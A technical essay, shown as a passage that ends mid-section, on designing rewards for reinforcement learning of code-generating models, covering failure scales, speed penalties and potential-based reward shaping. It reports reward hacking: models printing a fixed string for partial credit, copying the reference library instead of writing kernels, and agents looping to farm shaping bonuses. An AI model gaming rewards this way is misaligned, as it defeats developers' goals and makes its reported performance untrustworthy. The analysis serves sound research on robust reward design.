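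Paying for each passed test doesn't always work, even when the model starts with no full passes. On a harder *Manufactoria* family, Sun and colleagues found that the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off without a single full pass. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that none of the methods they tried, including ones with denser rewards, helped a model that never produced a correct answer on a graph-search task. Adding easier examples of the task to the training data did help, with no change to the learning algorithm. The choice of easier problems can matter. In DELTA, practice on a related family that also involved matching patterns prepared the model for the family it could not solve, while practice on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not.

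## What happens when failure types and running time are given numbers?

Failure types can at most be ranked. Most programmers would rather have a program that prints a wrong answer than one with a syntax error, but a test report doesn't show how much better the wrong answer is. The developer has to choose a number for that difference when building a reward, and the number determines which risks are worth taking. Even the ranking can be unclear, because a program that exceeds the time limit may use a correct but slow method, or it may be stuck in a loop. Running time is already a number, but the developer still has to decide how much lower a chance of passing to accept for each second saved.

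### Two scales for the same failures

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a language model with a reward of −1 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails any test and +1 for one that passes them all. They called this choice heuristic. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a finer scale. A program with a syntax error gets 0, and the reward rises by 0.2 at each of three steps: parsing, running without crashing and printing something. A program that passes tests earns 0.6 plus 0.4 times its pass rate.

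The scales are easier to compare if both run from 0 for a syntax error to 1 for a full pass. For CodeRL, this means replacing the reward r with (r + 1)/2, which does not change any preferences when the agent submits a single program.

| Outcome | CodeRL | CodeRL, rescaled | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
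| Wrong output, no test passed | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 9 of 10 tests passed | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| All tests passed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each outcome's number in the last two columns is also a probability. A gamble that gives a full pass with that probability, and a syntax error otherwise, is exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain. The scales match for crashes but differ for wrong answers.

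Suppose the agent can either submit a program that is certain to print a wrong answer or attempt a rewrite that passes every test with probability 0.4 and otherwise contains a syntax error. On CodeRL's scale, the rewrite has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the wrong answer gets −0.3, so the agent should attempt the rewrite. On SecureCodeRL's scale, the rewrite has an expected reward of 0.4 and the wrong answer gets 0.6, so the agent should submit the wrong answer. The binary reward favours the rewrite if it has any chance of passing.

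A developer who values only accepted programs therefore has no reason to score any failure above 0 except to help the model learn. This was Sijwali and Saha's reason. In their benchmark of three existing models, about 60% of the failures were wrong outputs and 25% were programs that printed nothing, often because of a missing print statement. A binary reward gives all of these failures the same score as syntax errors.

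Their experiment was too small to show whether the scale helped. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 prompts. In the best version, 60% of the programs had valid syntax, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, but in two other versions the share fell to 15% and 25%. The best version passed at least one test on one prompt, and the others passed none. Sijwali and Saha did not train a version with a binary reward for comparison, which they list as future work.

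The reported average rewards don't fit the scale either. The full reward is 0.6 times the score above plus 0.4 times a security score, which was 1 for every program. If 60% of the programs parse, the average must be at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.472, but the paper gives 0.41. The averages may have been calculated from the plain pass rate instead.

The scale also has a loophole, because a program earns 0.6 for printing any output. The small model in the previous section learned to print a fixed string for a credit of only 0.2.

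Credit for the early stages can still be useful. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward from static checking, which examines a program without running it. Used alone, it improved three of four models, and it cut training time by up to half for some of them.

### Failure scores over two turns

When a run can stop early, the position of zero on the reward scale matters as well as the gaps between rewards. *AgentConductor* trains an orchestrator, a model that decides which other language models work on a problem and which of them read each other's output. The orchestrator has at most two turns, and a pass ends the run. A pass earns 1.5, a wrong answer 1.0, exceeding the time limit 0.9, exceeding the memory limit 0.8, a crash 0.7 and a compilation error 0.6.

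All of these numbers are positive, so a failed first turn adds to the return. An immediate pass earns 1.5. A wrong answer followed by a pass earns 1.0 + 1.5γ, which is more if γ is above 1/3. Two wrong answers earn 1.0 + γ, which is more than an immediate pass if γ is above 1/2. The paper does not give a value for γ.

The orchestrator also receives a score in each turn for keeping communication between the models sparse. This score averaged 5.2 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. If the score is 5.2 in every turn, an immediate pass is worth 6.7 and a wrong answer followed by a pass is worth 6.2 + 6.7γ. Failing first then gives a higher reward for any γ above about 0.07.

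The system nevertheless solved 58.8% of the APPS problems, more than any other system in the paper's comparison. Without the rewards for execution errors it solved only 35.5%, so the failure scores seem to have helped training. The incentive to fail first may have done little harm because a separate model with fixed weights writes the code. This leaves the orchestrator few ways to fail on purpose and still pass on the next turn.

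Subtracting 1.5 from every execution score and dropping the sparsity score would remove the incentive, since an immediate pass would earn 0 and every other run would earn less. CodeRL's original scale also avoids the incentive, because it gives every failure a negative score. But under SecureCodeRL's scale, an agent that could try again after a failure would earn 0.6 + γ for a wrong answer followed by a pass, which is more than an immediate pass would earn if γ is above 0.4.

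### What a second is worth

Running time is a second cost, and its weight in the reward is an exchange rate between speed and correctness. Measure time as a share of the time limit, and let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, minus w times the running time. Policy X passes with probability 0.95 and always takes the full time limit. Policy Y passes with probability 0.6 and takes a tenth of it. Their expected rewards are

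X: 0.95 − w

Y: 0.6 − 0.1w

These are equal when 0.9w = 0.35, so the preference switches from X to Y at a weight of about 0.39. At that weight, the developer would give up 39 percentage points of the chance of passing to save one full time limit. With a limit of ten seconds, this is 3.9 points per second. If the developer doubles the limit and keeps w the same, this rate halves.

Alternatively, the developer can penalise running time only for correct programs. X then scores 0.95(1 − w) and Y scores 0.6(1 − 0.1w), so the switch from X to Y comes at w = 0.35/0.89, also about 0.39. The two penalties give nearly the same switching point because failed programs take as long as correct ones in this example.

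They can disagree if failures take different amounts of time. Suppose correct programs always use half the time limit. Policy V passes with probability 0.6, and its failures crash at once. Policy W passes with probability 0.65, and its failures run until the limit. With w = 0.2, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Penalty applies to | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 0.54 | 0.515 |
| Correct programs only | 0.54 | 0.585 |

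A penalty on every run favours V because its failures are quick. That is reasonable if the developer wants to save time on the test machines. If the developer wants a fast program for the user, the running time of a rejected program is irrelevant, and the second penalty is better.

*What Broke & Why* applies the same condition to all secondary scores by multiplying them by a gate that is close to zero when the answer is wrong. *Dora and Dave* (2026) uses a simple version for an agent that constructs algorithms for sending messages reliably between computers. A correct algorithm earns the negative of its cost, and an incorrect one receives a penalty that depends on how many required properties it violates. According to the paper, only the relative sizes of these numbers matter. If the penalty were smaller than the cost of a typical correct algorithm, the agent would get a higher reward by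 submitting an incorrect one.

A third approach is to set a constraint, such as minimising the expected running time among policies that pass with probability at least 0.9. Y is then ruled out however fast it is. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the constraint and maximise

λ × (probability of passing − 0.9) − expected running time

Dividing by λ and dropping the constant gives the probability of passing minus 1/λ times the expected running time. This is the same objective as with the penalty on every run, with w = 1/λ. Here, though, the developer chooses the required probability of passing and the training algorithm finds the weight. The algorithm raises λ when the policy passes too rarely and lowers it when the policy passes more often than required.

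The constrained problem can also have a solution that no fixed weight λ singles out. Choosing X six times out of seven and Y otherwise passes with probability exactly 0.9 and uses 87% of the time limit on average, compared with 100% for X alone. X alone is best when λ is above 2.57, and Y alone is best when it is below. At 2.57 the two policies and all mixtures of them tie, so maximising the reward does not favour this mixture over the others.

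### Seconds, speedups and logarithms

Developers who train models to write fast code often reward the speedup, which is a reference program's running time divided by the new program's. A higher speedup always means a shorter running time, but the relationship isn't affine, so ranking programs by average speedup can give a different order from ranking them by average running time. Suppose programs A and B are both always correct. A always takes half as long as the reference. B relies on a guess about the hardware, and is equally likely to take a quarter of the reference time or all of it.

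| Measure of speed | A | B | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, as a share of the reference | 0.5 | 0.625 | A |
| Average speedup | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Average base-2 logarithm of the speedup | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Average of 0.375 × (logarithm squared) | 0.375 | 0.75 | B |

The last measure comes from *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's graphics processors. Its reward adds 0.4 for a kernel that compiles, 1.0 for a correct one and this speed term, up to a maximum of 1.5.

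The kernel reward that Baronio and colleagues used also favours risk. A correct kernel gets 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one gets 0. A kernel that is certain to be correct and as fast as the reference therefore gets 1.3. A kernel that is three times as fast but works only 40% of the time gets slightly more on average, 0.4 × 3.3 = 1.32.

Baronio and colleagues observed that the version of the model trained on single attempts concentrated on correctness instead of trying risky optimisations. The version trained over several attempts took more risks. They tested both on 100 new tasks, with 16 runs of eight attempts per task, and took the best kernel for each task. Both versions found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, compared with 56% for the untrained model. The average speedup, counting tasks without a correct kernel as 0, was 1.10 for the multi-attempt version, 0.85 for the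 single-attempt version and 0.53 for the untrained model. The discounted sum of scores worked best over eight attempts, but taking the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better when there were fewer attempts.

A model can also earn 1.3 by copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Baronio and colleagues saw smaller models do this in early experiments, so they gave a score of 0 to any answer that used the reference library's own operators. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes the same trick and a milder problem it calls lazy optimisation, in which a model writes real kernels that are correct but hardly faster than the reference. *MusaCoder* also counts kernels with implausibly large speedups as failures.

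### Combining correctness and speed in training

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining the two goals on competitive programming problems. They first needed a reliable way to measure running time. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and rerunning identical code on the training machines changed its rank among human solutions by an average of 41 percentage points. They therefore generated tests with larger inputs and ran the programs on separate, isolated machines.

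The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, after 10,000 training steps. In the second column of results, a program counts as fast if it ranks in the fastest half of human solutions to the same problem, and in the third, if it ranks in the fastest 30%.

| Reward | Correct | Correct, fastest half | Correct, fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
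| 1 if correct and in the fastest 30%, otherwise −1 | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| −1 if incorrect, 0 to 1 by speed if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| −1 if incorrect, 0.5 to 1 by speed if correct | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |
| Separate credit for correctness and speed, added up | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repeated runs suggest that differences of less than about two points in the first two columns could be due to chance. Correctness fell 11 points with the added-up reward, which Chambon and colleagues attribute to its credit for fast but wrong programs. When speed was the only goal, the model stopped writing correct programs.

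The reward in the second row did best on speed, with no measurable loss of correctness. Because it has only two values, it is equivalent to an acceptance cost with a stricter test, which a program passes only if it is both correct and fast. The developer no longer needs to choose a weight for time, but choosing the speed threshold involves a similar judgement, because a correct program that is too slow scores the same as one with a syntax error.

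The rewards in the next two rows penalise only correct programs, and use a program's rank in place of its running time. If we rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, the penalty weights are 0.5 and 0.25. With the smaller weight, correctness did not improve and the programs became slower, even though a smaller weight should protect correctness by making a fast but unreliable program less attractive. Chambon and colleagues suspect that continuous speed scores let too much timing noise into training.

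The form of the reward mattered less for a stronger model. With the added-up reward, 68.3% of programs from CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, were correct and 49.9% were in the fastest half, compared with 70.2% and 50.4% with the two-valued reward. On LiveCodeBench problems, however, the two-valued reward lowered CWM's share of correct programs from 56.4% with standard training to 53.9%.

*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a scale for failures with a reward for speed. The reward is −0.05 for a response without a usable program, 0 for a program that does not compile, 0.05 for one that crashes and 0.10 for one that prints a wrong answer. A correct program receives the fraction it closes of the speed gap between a slow baseline and an expert's program, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and another 0.10 if it matches the expert's program. The reward for a correct program ranges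 from 0.15 to 1.26.

Every correct program therefore earns more than every failed one, but an agent that maximises its average reward may still choose a program that will probably fail. A correct program that is no faster than the baseline earns 0.15. A program with a 5% chance of matching the expert and a 95% chance of giving a wrong answer earns 0.063 + 0.095 = 0.158 on average.

The trained model took much less risk than that. On 306 test tasks, training raised Qwen3-32B's share of correct programs from 11.1% to 54.6%, and the average share of the gap closed from 8.1% to 38.6%. Training with a reward for correctness alone gave 50.0% and 29.0%, with a reward for running time alone 37.9% and 24.7%, and without the scale for failures 39.5% and 24.2%.

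These comparisons are uncertain because Jing and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. Removing just the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert also lowered correctness, to 39.9%. It's hard to see why such a small bonus for speed would affect correctness so much, so part of the difference between versions is probably chance.

### What a cap on the time term hides

Most of these rewards limit how much speed can affect the score. RLPF gives the same score to a correct program slightly slower than the baseline and to one a hundred times slower. The speed term in *AMDKernelVault* reaches its maximum at a speedup of four, so a kernel eight times as fast as the reference gets no more reward than one four times as fast. *AMDKernelVault* justifies the cap as protection against noisy measurements. It also reports that speedups in training usually stay well below the cap and that the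 cap's exact value makes little difference.

A cap on a time penalty can also favour a program that is slower on average. Suppose the penalty grows with running time up to ten seconds and then stays at 1, as in PYTHALAB-MERA's reward. One program always takes 20 seconds, so its penalty is 1. Another is equally likely to take one second or 100, so its average penalty is only 0.55, even though its average running time is 50.5 seconds. This happens because time beyond the cap adds no penalty, so a chance of a quick run can outweigh the risk of a very slow one. Raising the cap to 100 seconds would correct the order here, with average penalties of 0.2 and 0.505. A time limit on the tests creates a similar problem, but no choice of penalty can fix it, because nobody knows how long a program would have taken if it had not been stopped at the limit.

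## Which kinds of partial credit leave the best policy unchanged?

Partial credit leaves the best policy unchanged if it adds up to the same total in every run. One way to do this is to give the agent credit when its program improves, take credit back when the program gets worse, and take back whatever is left when the run ends. This is potential-based shaping, and it works for any task and any way of scoring progress. It can't help an agent that submits only one program, because the run ends with that submission and the agent has to return the credit immediately.

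### Credit that an agent can collect in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

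Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal after the last one. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the developer adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1. Without a time limit, an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually earns more than one that goes to the goal.

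The same thing happened in a small experiment in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues. Their agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse as training went on, because it found a loop that gave more reward than reaching the goal.

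A coding agent can find such a loop too. Suppose there are ten tests, and the developer adds 0.1 to the binary reward for each test that passes now but failed on the previous attempt, with no penalty for breaking a test. If one program passes the first five tests and another passes the last five, an agent that alternates between them earns 0.5 on every attempt. With γ = 1, five such attempts earn 2.5, while a program that passes everything at once earns 2, with 1 for the ten tests and 1 for being accepted.

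The developer could instead reward each test only the first time it passes. This removes the loop, but the agent still keeps 0.1 for every test it has ever passed. A policy that always reaches nine tests and never ten gets 0.9. A policy that passes all ten with probability 0.4 and otherwise passes none gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, so the policy that never succeeds still gets the higher reward.

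### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward without these problems. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. On each step the agent receives its usual reward plus the shaping term

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In Klassen's example with γ = 1, the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions add 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step back. Going forward and back therefore has a total cost of 2, the same as without the bonus.

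The theorem is that adding such terms to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment. To prove it, call the states of a run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted terms. For three steps they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. For N steps the sum is

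γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first part shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run does end, the developer can make the first part zero by setting Φ = 0 in every terminal state. In both cases the shaping terms change the return by −Φ(s₀). No policy can affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

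The same sum can start from any state in the middle of a run, so the value of each state s changes by −Φ(s) under every policy. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, just as optimal ones stay optimal. For example, a policy whose expected return was 0.05 below the best is still 0.05 below it.

Potentials suit tasks with recognisable stages. Ng and colleagues built them from the distance to a goal and from the number of subgoals reached. In one of their tasks, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, which resembles a program working through a sequence of checks.

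### Five checks passed, twice

In the earlier example with six fail-fast checks, suppose Φ is 0.1 for each check that the latest program passed, except that Φ is 0 before the first program and in every terminal state. Suppose also that γ = 0.9, the first two attempts pass five checks each, and the third is accepted.

| Attempt | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping term | Weight | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
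| 0: five checks passed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1: five checks passed | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.9 | −0.045 |
| 2: accepted | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.81 | −0.405 |

The weighted terms add up to 0. The agent receives credit for its first near miss, loses 0.05 to discounting when it repeats the near miss, and loses the rest of the credit when the program is accepted.

With the binary reward included, this run has a return of 0.81, the same as without shaping. An immediate pass has a return of 1. Three near misses produce the same three shaping terms and a return of 0, since the run ends when the budget is spent. The runs are again in the right order, unlike under the clipped reward in PYTHALAB-MERA.

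### Why the potential must be zero wherever a run ends

The remainder γ^N Φ(last state) depends on where the run ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but the developer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore chooses the first terminal state, the worse ending, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

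The rule also covers runs that stop because time or attempts have run out. Suppose the developer sets Φ to 0 for accepted programs but leaves it at 0.1 per passed check when time or attempts run out. The agent has one attempt left, and its last program passed five checks. It can submit another near miss or try a rewrite that passes with probability p and otherwise has a syntax error.

- The near miss earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05.
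- The rewrite earns p − 0.5 on average.

The agent therefore tries the rewrite only if p is above 0.45. If Φ is also 0 at the end of the budget, the near miss earns −0.5, and the rewrite is better for any p above zero, as under the binary reward.

So a program that passes five checks needs a potential of 0.5 when attempts remain and 0 when none do. This fits the definition of a potential, because the state includes the number of attempts used. Grześ makes the same point more generally: a state needs a potential of 0 only in runs that end there, and can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue.

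Two other plausible rules don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In a 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed setting the last shaping term to zero instead of the last potential. In the example with two near misses and a pass, the agent would then keep 0.45 − 0.045 = 0.405, so its return would be 0.81 + 0.405 = 1.215, more than the 1 it would earn by passing at once. The other rule, as Grześ points out, is in the original paper, which required the shaping terms to be zero for steps that start in a goal state. Software that stops at the goal never takes such a step, so this requirement doesn't affect the return.

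The theory for endless tasks explains the missing amount. It treats the end of a run as a state in which the agent stays forever. If that state has potential c, every further step adds a shaping term of γc − c. The discounted sum of these terms is −c, which cancels the credit for entering the state. Software that stops the run omits these terms, but if c is set to 0, they are all 0 and omitting them changes nothing.

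With γ = 1, a nonzero potential at the end leaves the best policy unchanged if every run ends and all endings have the same potential, since it then adds the same amount to every run. Klassen's goal has a potential of 9 for this reason. With γ below 1, even a single goal needs a potential of 0, because γ^N depends on how long the agent takes to reach it.

### An agent with one submission

Now suppose the budget is a single attempt. The state before the attempt contains only the user's request, and the state after it is terminal. The shaping term is

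γ × 0 − Φ(request) = −Φ(request)

This number can differ between requests, but for a given request it is the same for every program the agent might submit, so a program that passes nine tests receives the same added reward as one that passes none.

No choice of potential can therefore reproduce credit for the pass rate in this setting. A developer who trains a model on single programs and rewards the share of tests passed has changed the objective. Most of the pass-rate experiments described earlier did this. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that shaping cannot create an incentive to end in a goal state instead of some other terminal state, so that incentive has to come from the original reward.

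The developer might try to get round this by treating each line of the program as a step. That creates states in the middle of a run, but the tests usually can't measure how good half a program is. Checks that work on incomplete code, such as a syntax check, could supply a potential.

Giving the agent a second attempt is more promising. If its first program passes 90% of the tests and Φ is the pass rate, the agent receives 0.81 after that attempt (with γ = 0.9) and loses 0.9 after the next. It therefore gets feedback on its first program, and the two amounts still sum to zero after discounting.

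### A constant shift is a constant potential

An earlier section showed by direct calculation that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when runs stop early, and worked out the reward adjustment that corrects this. Potential-based shaping gives the same adjustment with a two-line derivation.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, needed it for reward centring, a technique that subtracts an estimate b of the average reward from every reward. Researchers had previously limited centring to tasks that never end. De Asis and colleagues set Φ = b/(1 − γ) in every state where the run continues. An ordinary step then has the shaping term

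γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = −b

and a step into a terminal state, where Φ = 0, has the term −b/(1 − γ). For b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the developer subtracts 0.5 from each ordinary reward and 5 from the last one. If the developer subtracts 0.5 from the last reward too, the shift is no longer potential-based and can change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko, who describe constant shifts in the same way, note that an earlier analysis of such shifts had missed the need for a zero potential at the end.

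The formula divides by 1 − γ, so it is undefined at γ = 1. De Asis and colleagues therefore give a second version with Φ = b, which subtracts (1 − γ)b from the reward on each step before the last and b from the reward on the last step. At γ = 1, only the last reward changes.

For a coding agent with a fixed budget, a potential that depends on the number of attempts left is more convenient. To add b to the reward for each attempt, let a state with m attempts left have the potential

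Φ = −b(1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1))

When the agent fails, m falls by one and the shaping term is b. When the budget runs out, m and the potential are both 0, so the run needs no correction. When the agent passes with m attempts left, counting the current one, the term is b(1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1)). This is b for the current attempt plus a discounted b for each attempt the agent no longer needs, which matches the direct calculation. The formula also works at γ = 1, where the term is mb.

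### What exactly stays the same

Potential-based shaping preserves more than the best policy, and some other changes to the reward also preserve the best policy. For a known environment, mathematicians have worked out exactly which changes preserve each of the three kinds of equivalence between rewards described in the first section.

| What stays the same | Changes to the reward that achieve this |
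|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the best actions best in every state |
| The ranking of all policies | Potential-based shaping, multiplying by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Preferences between all gambles over runs | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and multiplying by a positive constant |

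(In the last row, the reward for steps that can never occur may also change freely.)

The first and last rows come from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, whose theorem 3.2 makes the first one precise. A new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

average of [new reward + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)

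for every action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ is the value of each state under the new reward. A developer can choose these values freely, as long as the actions that used to be best reach them and all others fall short.

The pass rate meets this condition for the three programs from the first section, which score 1 (A), 0.9 (B) and 0 (C). With a single attempt, Ψ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A's score equals this drop of 1, while B's and C's scores are lower.

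Theorem 3.12 covers the last row. The requirement about starting states matters when the gambles mix different tasks. If Φ is 0 for an easy request and 0.5 for a hard one, shaping lowers every return on the hard request by 0.5. That could reverse a preference between a good run on the hard request and a mediocre run on the easy one. The policy doesn't affect which request arrives, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank. Skalse and Abate also prove a converse. If two rewards always give runs from a given starting state returns that differ by a fixed constant, the rewards must differ by potential-based shaping.

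The paper with these two theorems left the ranking of all policies as an open question. Skalse and Abate answered it with the result in the middle row, discussed earlier with the bonus for a fast test server.

Ng and colleagues also proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping is necessary as well as sufficient, because any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Their theorem covers a developer who knows nothing about the environment or the original reward and wants an added term that leaves the best policy unchanged whatever they are. In the table, the environment is fixed, and in the first row the original reward is fixed as well, so that row can allow more freedom without contradicting the theorem.

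Suppose the developer subtracts 0.5 from the binary reward for programs that pass no tests, such as C. This deduction is not potential-based, because with one attempt a potential-based term must be the same for B and C. If the agent can write A, the deduction is harmless, because A is still the only optimal choice. If the agent can write only B and C, they tie under the binary reward, and the deduction makes B the only optimal choice. Whether the deduction is safe therefore depends on what the agent can write, which the developer usually doesn't know in advance.

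The original proof that partial credit must come from a potential allowed any state to follow any other. A coding agent is more restricted, since it can't go from its first attempt to its fourth. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that even when the developer knows some transitions are impossible, only potentials leave the best policy unchanged for every reward. The proof requires that when two different states can come next, different actions can lead to them. Coding agents normally satisfy this condition, because different programs lead to different histories.

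A term can also be potential-based when its formula doesn't make this obvious. The penalty of 0.1 times the attempt number was harmless when every run had three attempts. With γ = 0.9, it equals the shaping term for potentials of 0.252, 0.28 and 0.2 before the first, second and third attempts, and 0 at the end. For example, the term for the second attempt is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.1.

### The reward need not be an affine function of the cost

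The attempt-number penalty showed that Iscan's affine condition is not necessary when every run has the same length. With potential-based shaping, it isn't necessary when runs stop early either. One counterexample is a reward equal to the negative of the acceptance cost plus the shaping terms from the example with five checks.

| Attempt | Acceptance cost | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
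| 0: five checks passed | 1 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| 1: five checks passed | 1 | −0.05 | −1.05 |
| 2: accepted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first two attempts have the same cost but different rewards, so no formula b − aC can produce both rewards. The return is −0.55 − 0.9 × 1.05 − 0.81 × 0.5 = −1.9, and the total cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The return equals minus the total cost in every run, so maximising the return and minimising the total cost rank all policies identically.

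Here the return of the whole run is still an affine function of the total cost, as the strictest sense of equivalence requires. A developer who only wants the same optimal policy doesn't need this. For example, using the pass rate as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the agent is certain to be able to write A, even though the return is not an affine function of the total cost.

The choice of starting reward still matters. Adding the same shaping terms to the binary reward leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. When runs stop early, that ranking can differ from the ranking by total cost, and no potential that is zero at the end will remove the difference.

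### Potentials that change during training

A developer may want to revise the potentials as the model improves, for instance by giving less credit for a check that the model now almost always passes. The proof depends on the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state being the same as the potential added when it entered. If Φ changes in between, the two amounts may differ.

Suppose the first program passes five checks and earns a shaping term of 0.45. The training software then halves all the potentials, and the second program is accepted. The second shaping term subtracts 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the agent's return is 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.125, which is higher than if the first program had been accepted.

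In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that the guarantee survives if each potential carries a date. As Harutyunyan and colleagues explain, the shaping term becomes

γΦ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(current state, time of arrival here)

The software has to store the old potential and subtract that value. In the example, this would subtract the full 0.5, and the agent's return would be 0.9.

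Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates potentials that change from those that only appear to. A potential that depends on the current step of a plan or on the attempt number only appears to change, because it is a fixed function of a state that includes that step or number. But if the developer recalculates each test's weight from how often the current model passes it, the function itself changes, and the original theorem no longer covers it.

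Several methods try to add an arbitrary bonus without changing the optimal policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues let the agent learn potentials during training so that, on average, the shaping terms match whatever bonus the developer supplies. Because these potentials depend on the action as well as the state, the potential of the first action remains after the others cancel, and the agent can change it by choosing a different first action. Harutyunyan and colleagues start all potentials at zero to remove this remainder, but the learned potentials don't stay at zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study found cases in which this method changes the optimal policy.

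Forbes and colleagues also describe two simpler methods. One adds the bonus during the run and subtracts all of it on the last step. When γ = 0.9, an agent that received a bonus of 0.5 on each of its first two attempts would lose 0.5/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.17, on the third and last. The other method multiplies the bonus by a factor that falls steadily to zero before training ends. This is a gradual version of training on partial credit first and then switching to the binary reward. It preserves only the final objective, so the model still needs enough training after the bonus has gone to unlearn any bad habits.

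They tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Neither did better than adding the bonus without protection. Their own method, ADOPS, outperformed the unprotected bonus. It adjusts the bonus only when it would make a worse action look better than the best one, or the reverse. ADOPS uses the freedom in the first row of the table, and Forbes and colleagues prove that it allows bonuses that no potential can express. However, the exact version requires the true value of every action, and the agent has only learned estimates, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

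Reward centring has a smaller version of the same problem, because the estimate b changes during training. De Asis and colleagues acknowledge that the shaping argument assumes a fixed b. They show separately that learning with a changing b is equivalent to adding one adjustable constant to all the estimated values, and convergence results already exist for that case.

According to Bahrpeyma, there is still little theory on how changing potentials interact with the approximations in modern training, such as learning from stored runs. Coding agents have short runs, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by revising the potentials only between runs. Every run then uses one fixed Φ, and its shaping terms cancel as in the original proof. If the algorithm also learns from stored runs, the developer can recalculate their shaping terms with the current potentials, so that each stored run also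 uses a single Φ.

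## If the best policy is the same, does learning go the same way?

Learning can differ even when maximising a reward and minimising a cost have the same best policy. An agent in training has to approach that policy through many small updates, whose size and direction may depend on how the developer writes the reward. Some algorithms cancel both constants, a and b, in r = b − aC. Others learn more slowly, or try different options, when either constant changes.

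### What GRPO and RLOO do with the two constants

GRPO and RLOO, the training algorithms from the pass-rate experiments, both compare programs within a group. With G programs in the group and one reward for each, the advantage of program i is

GRPO: (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group + ε)

RLOO: rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards

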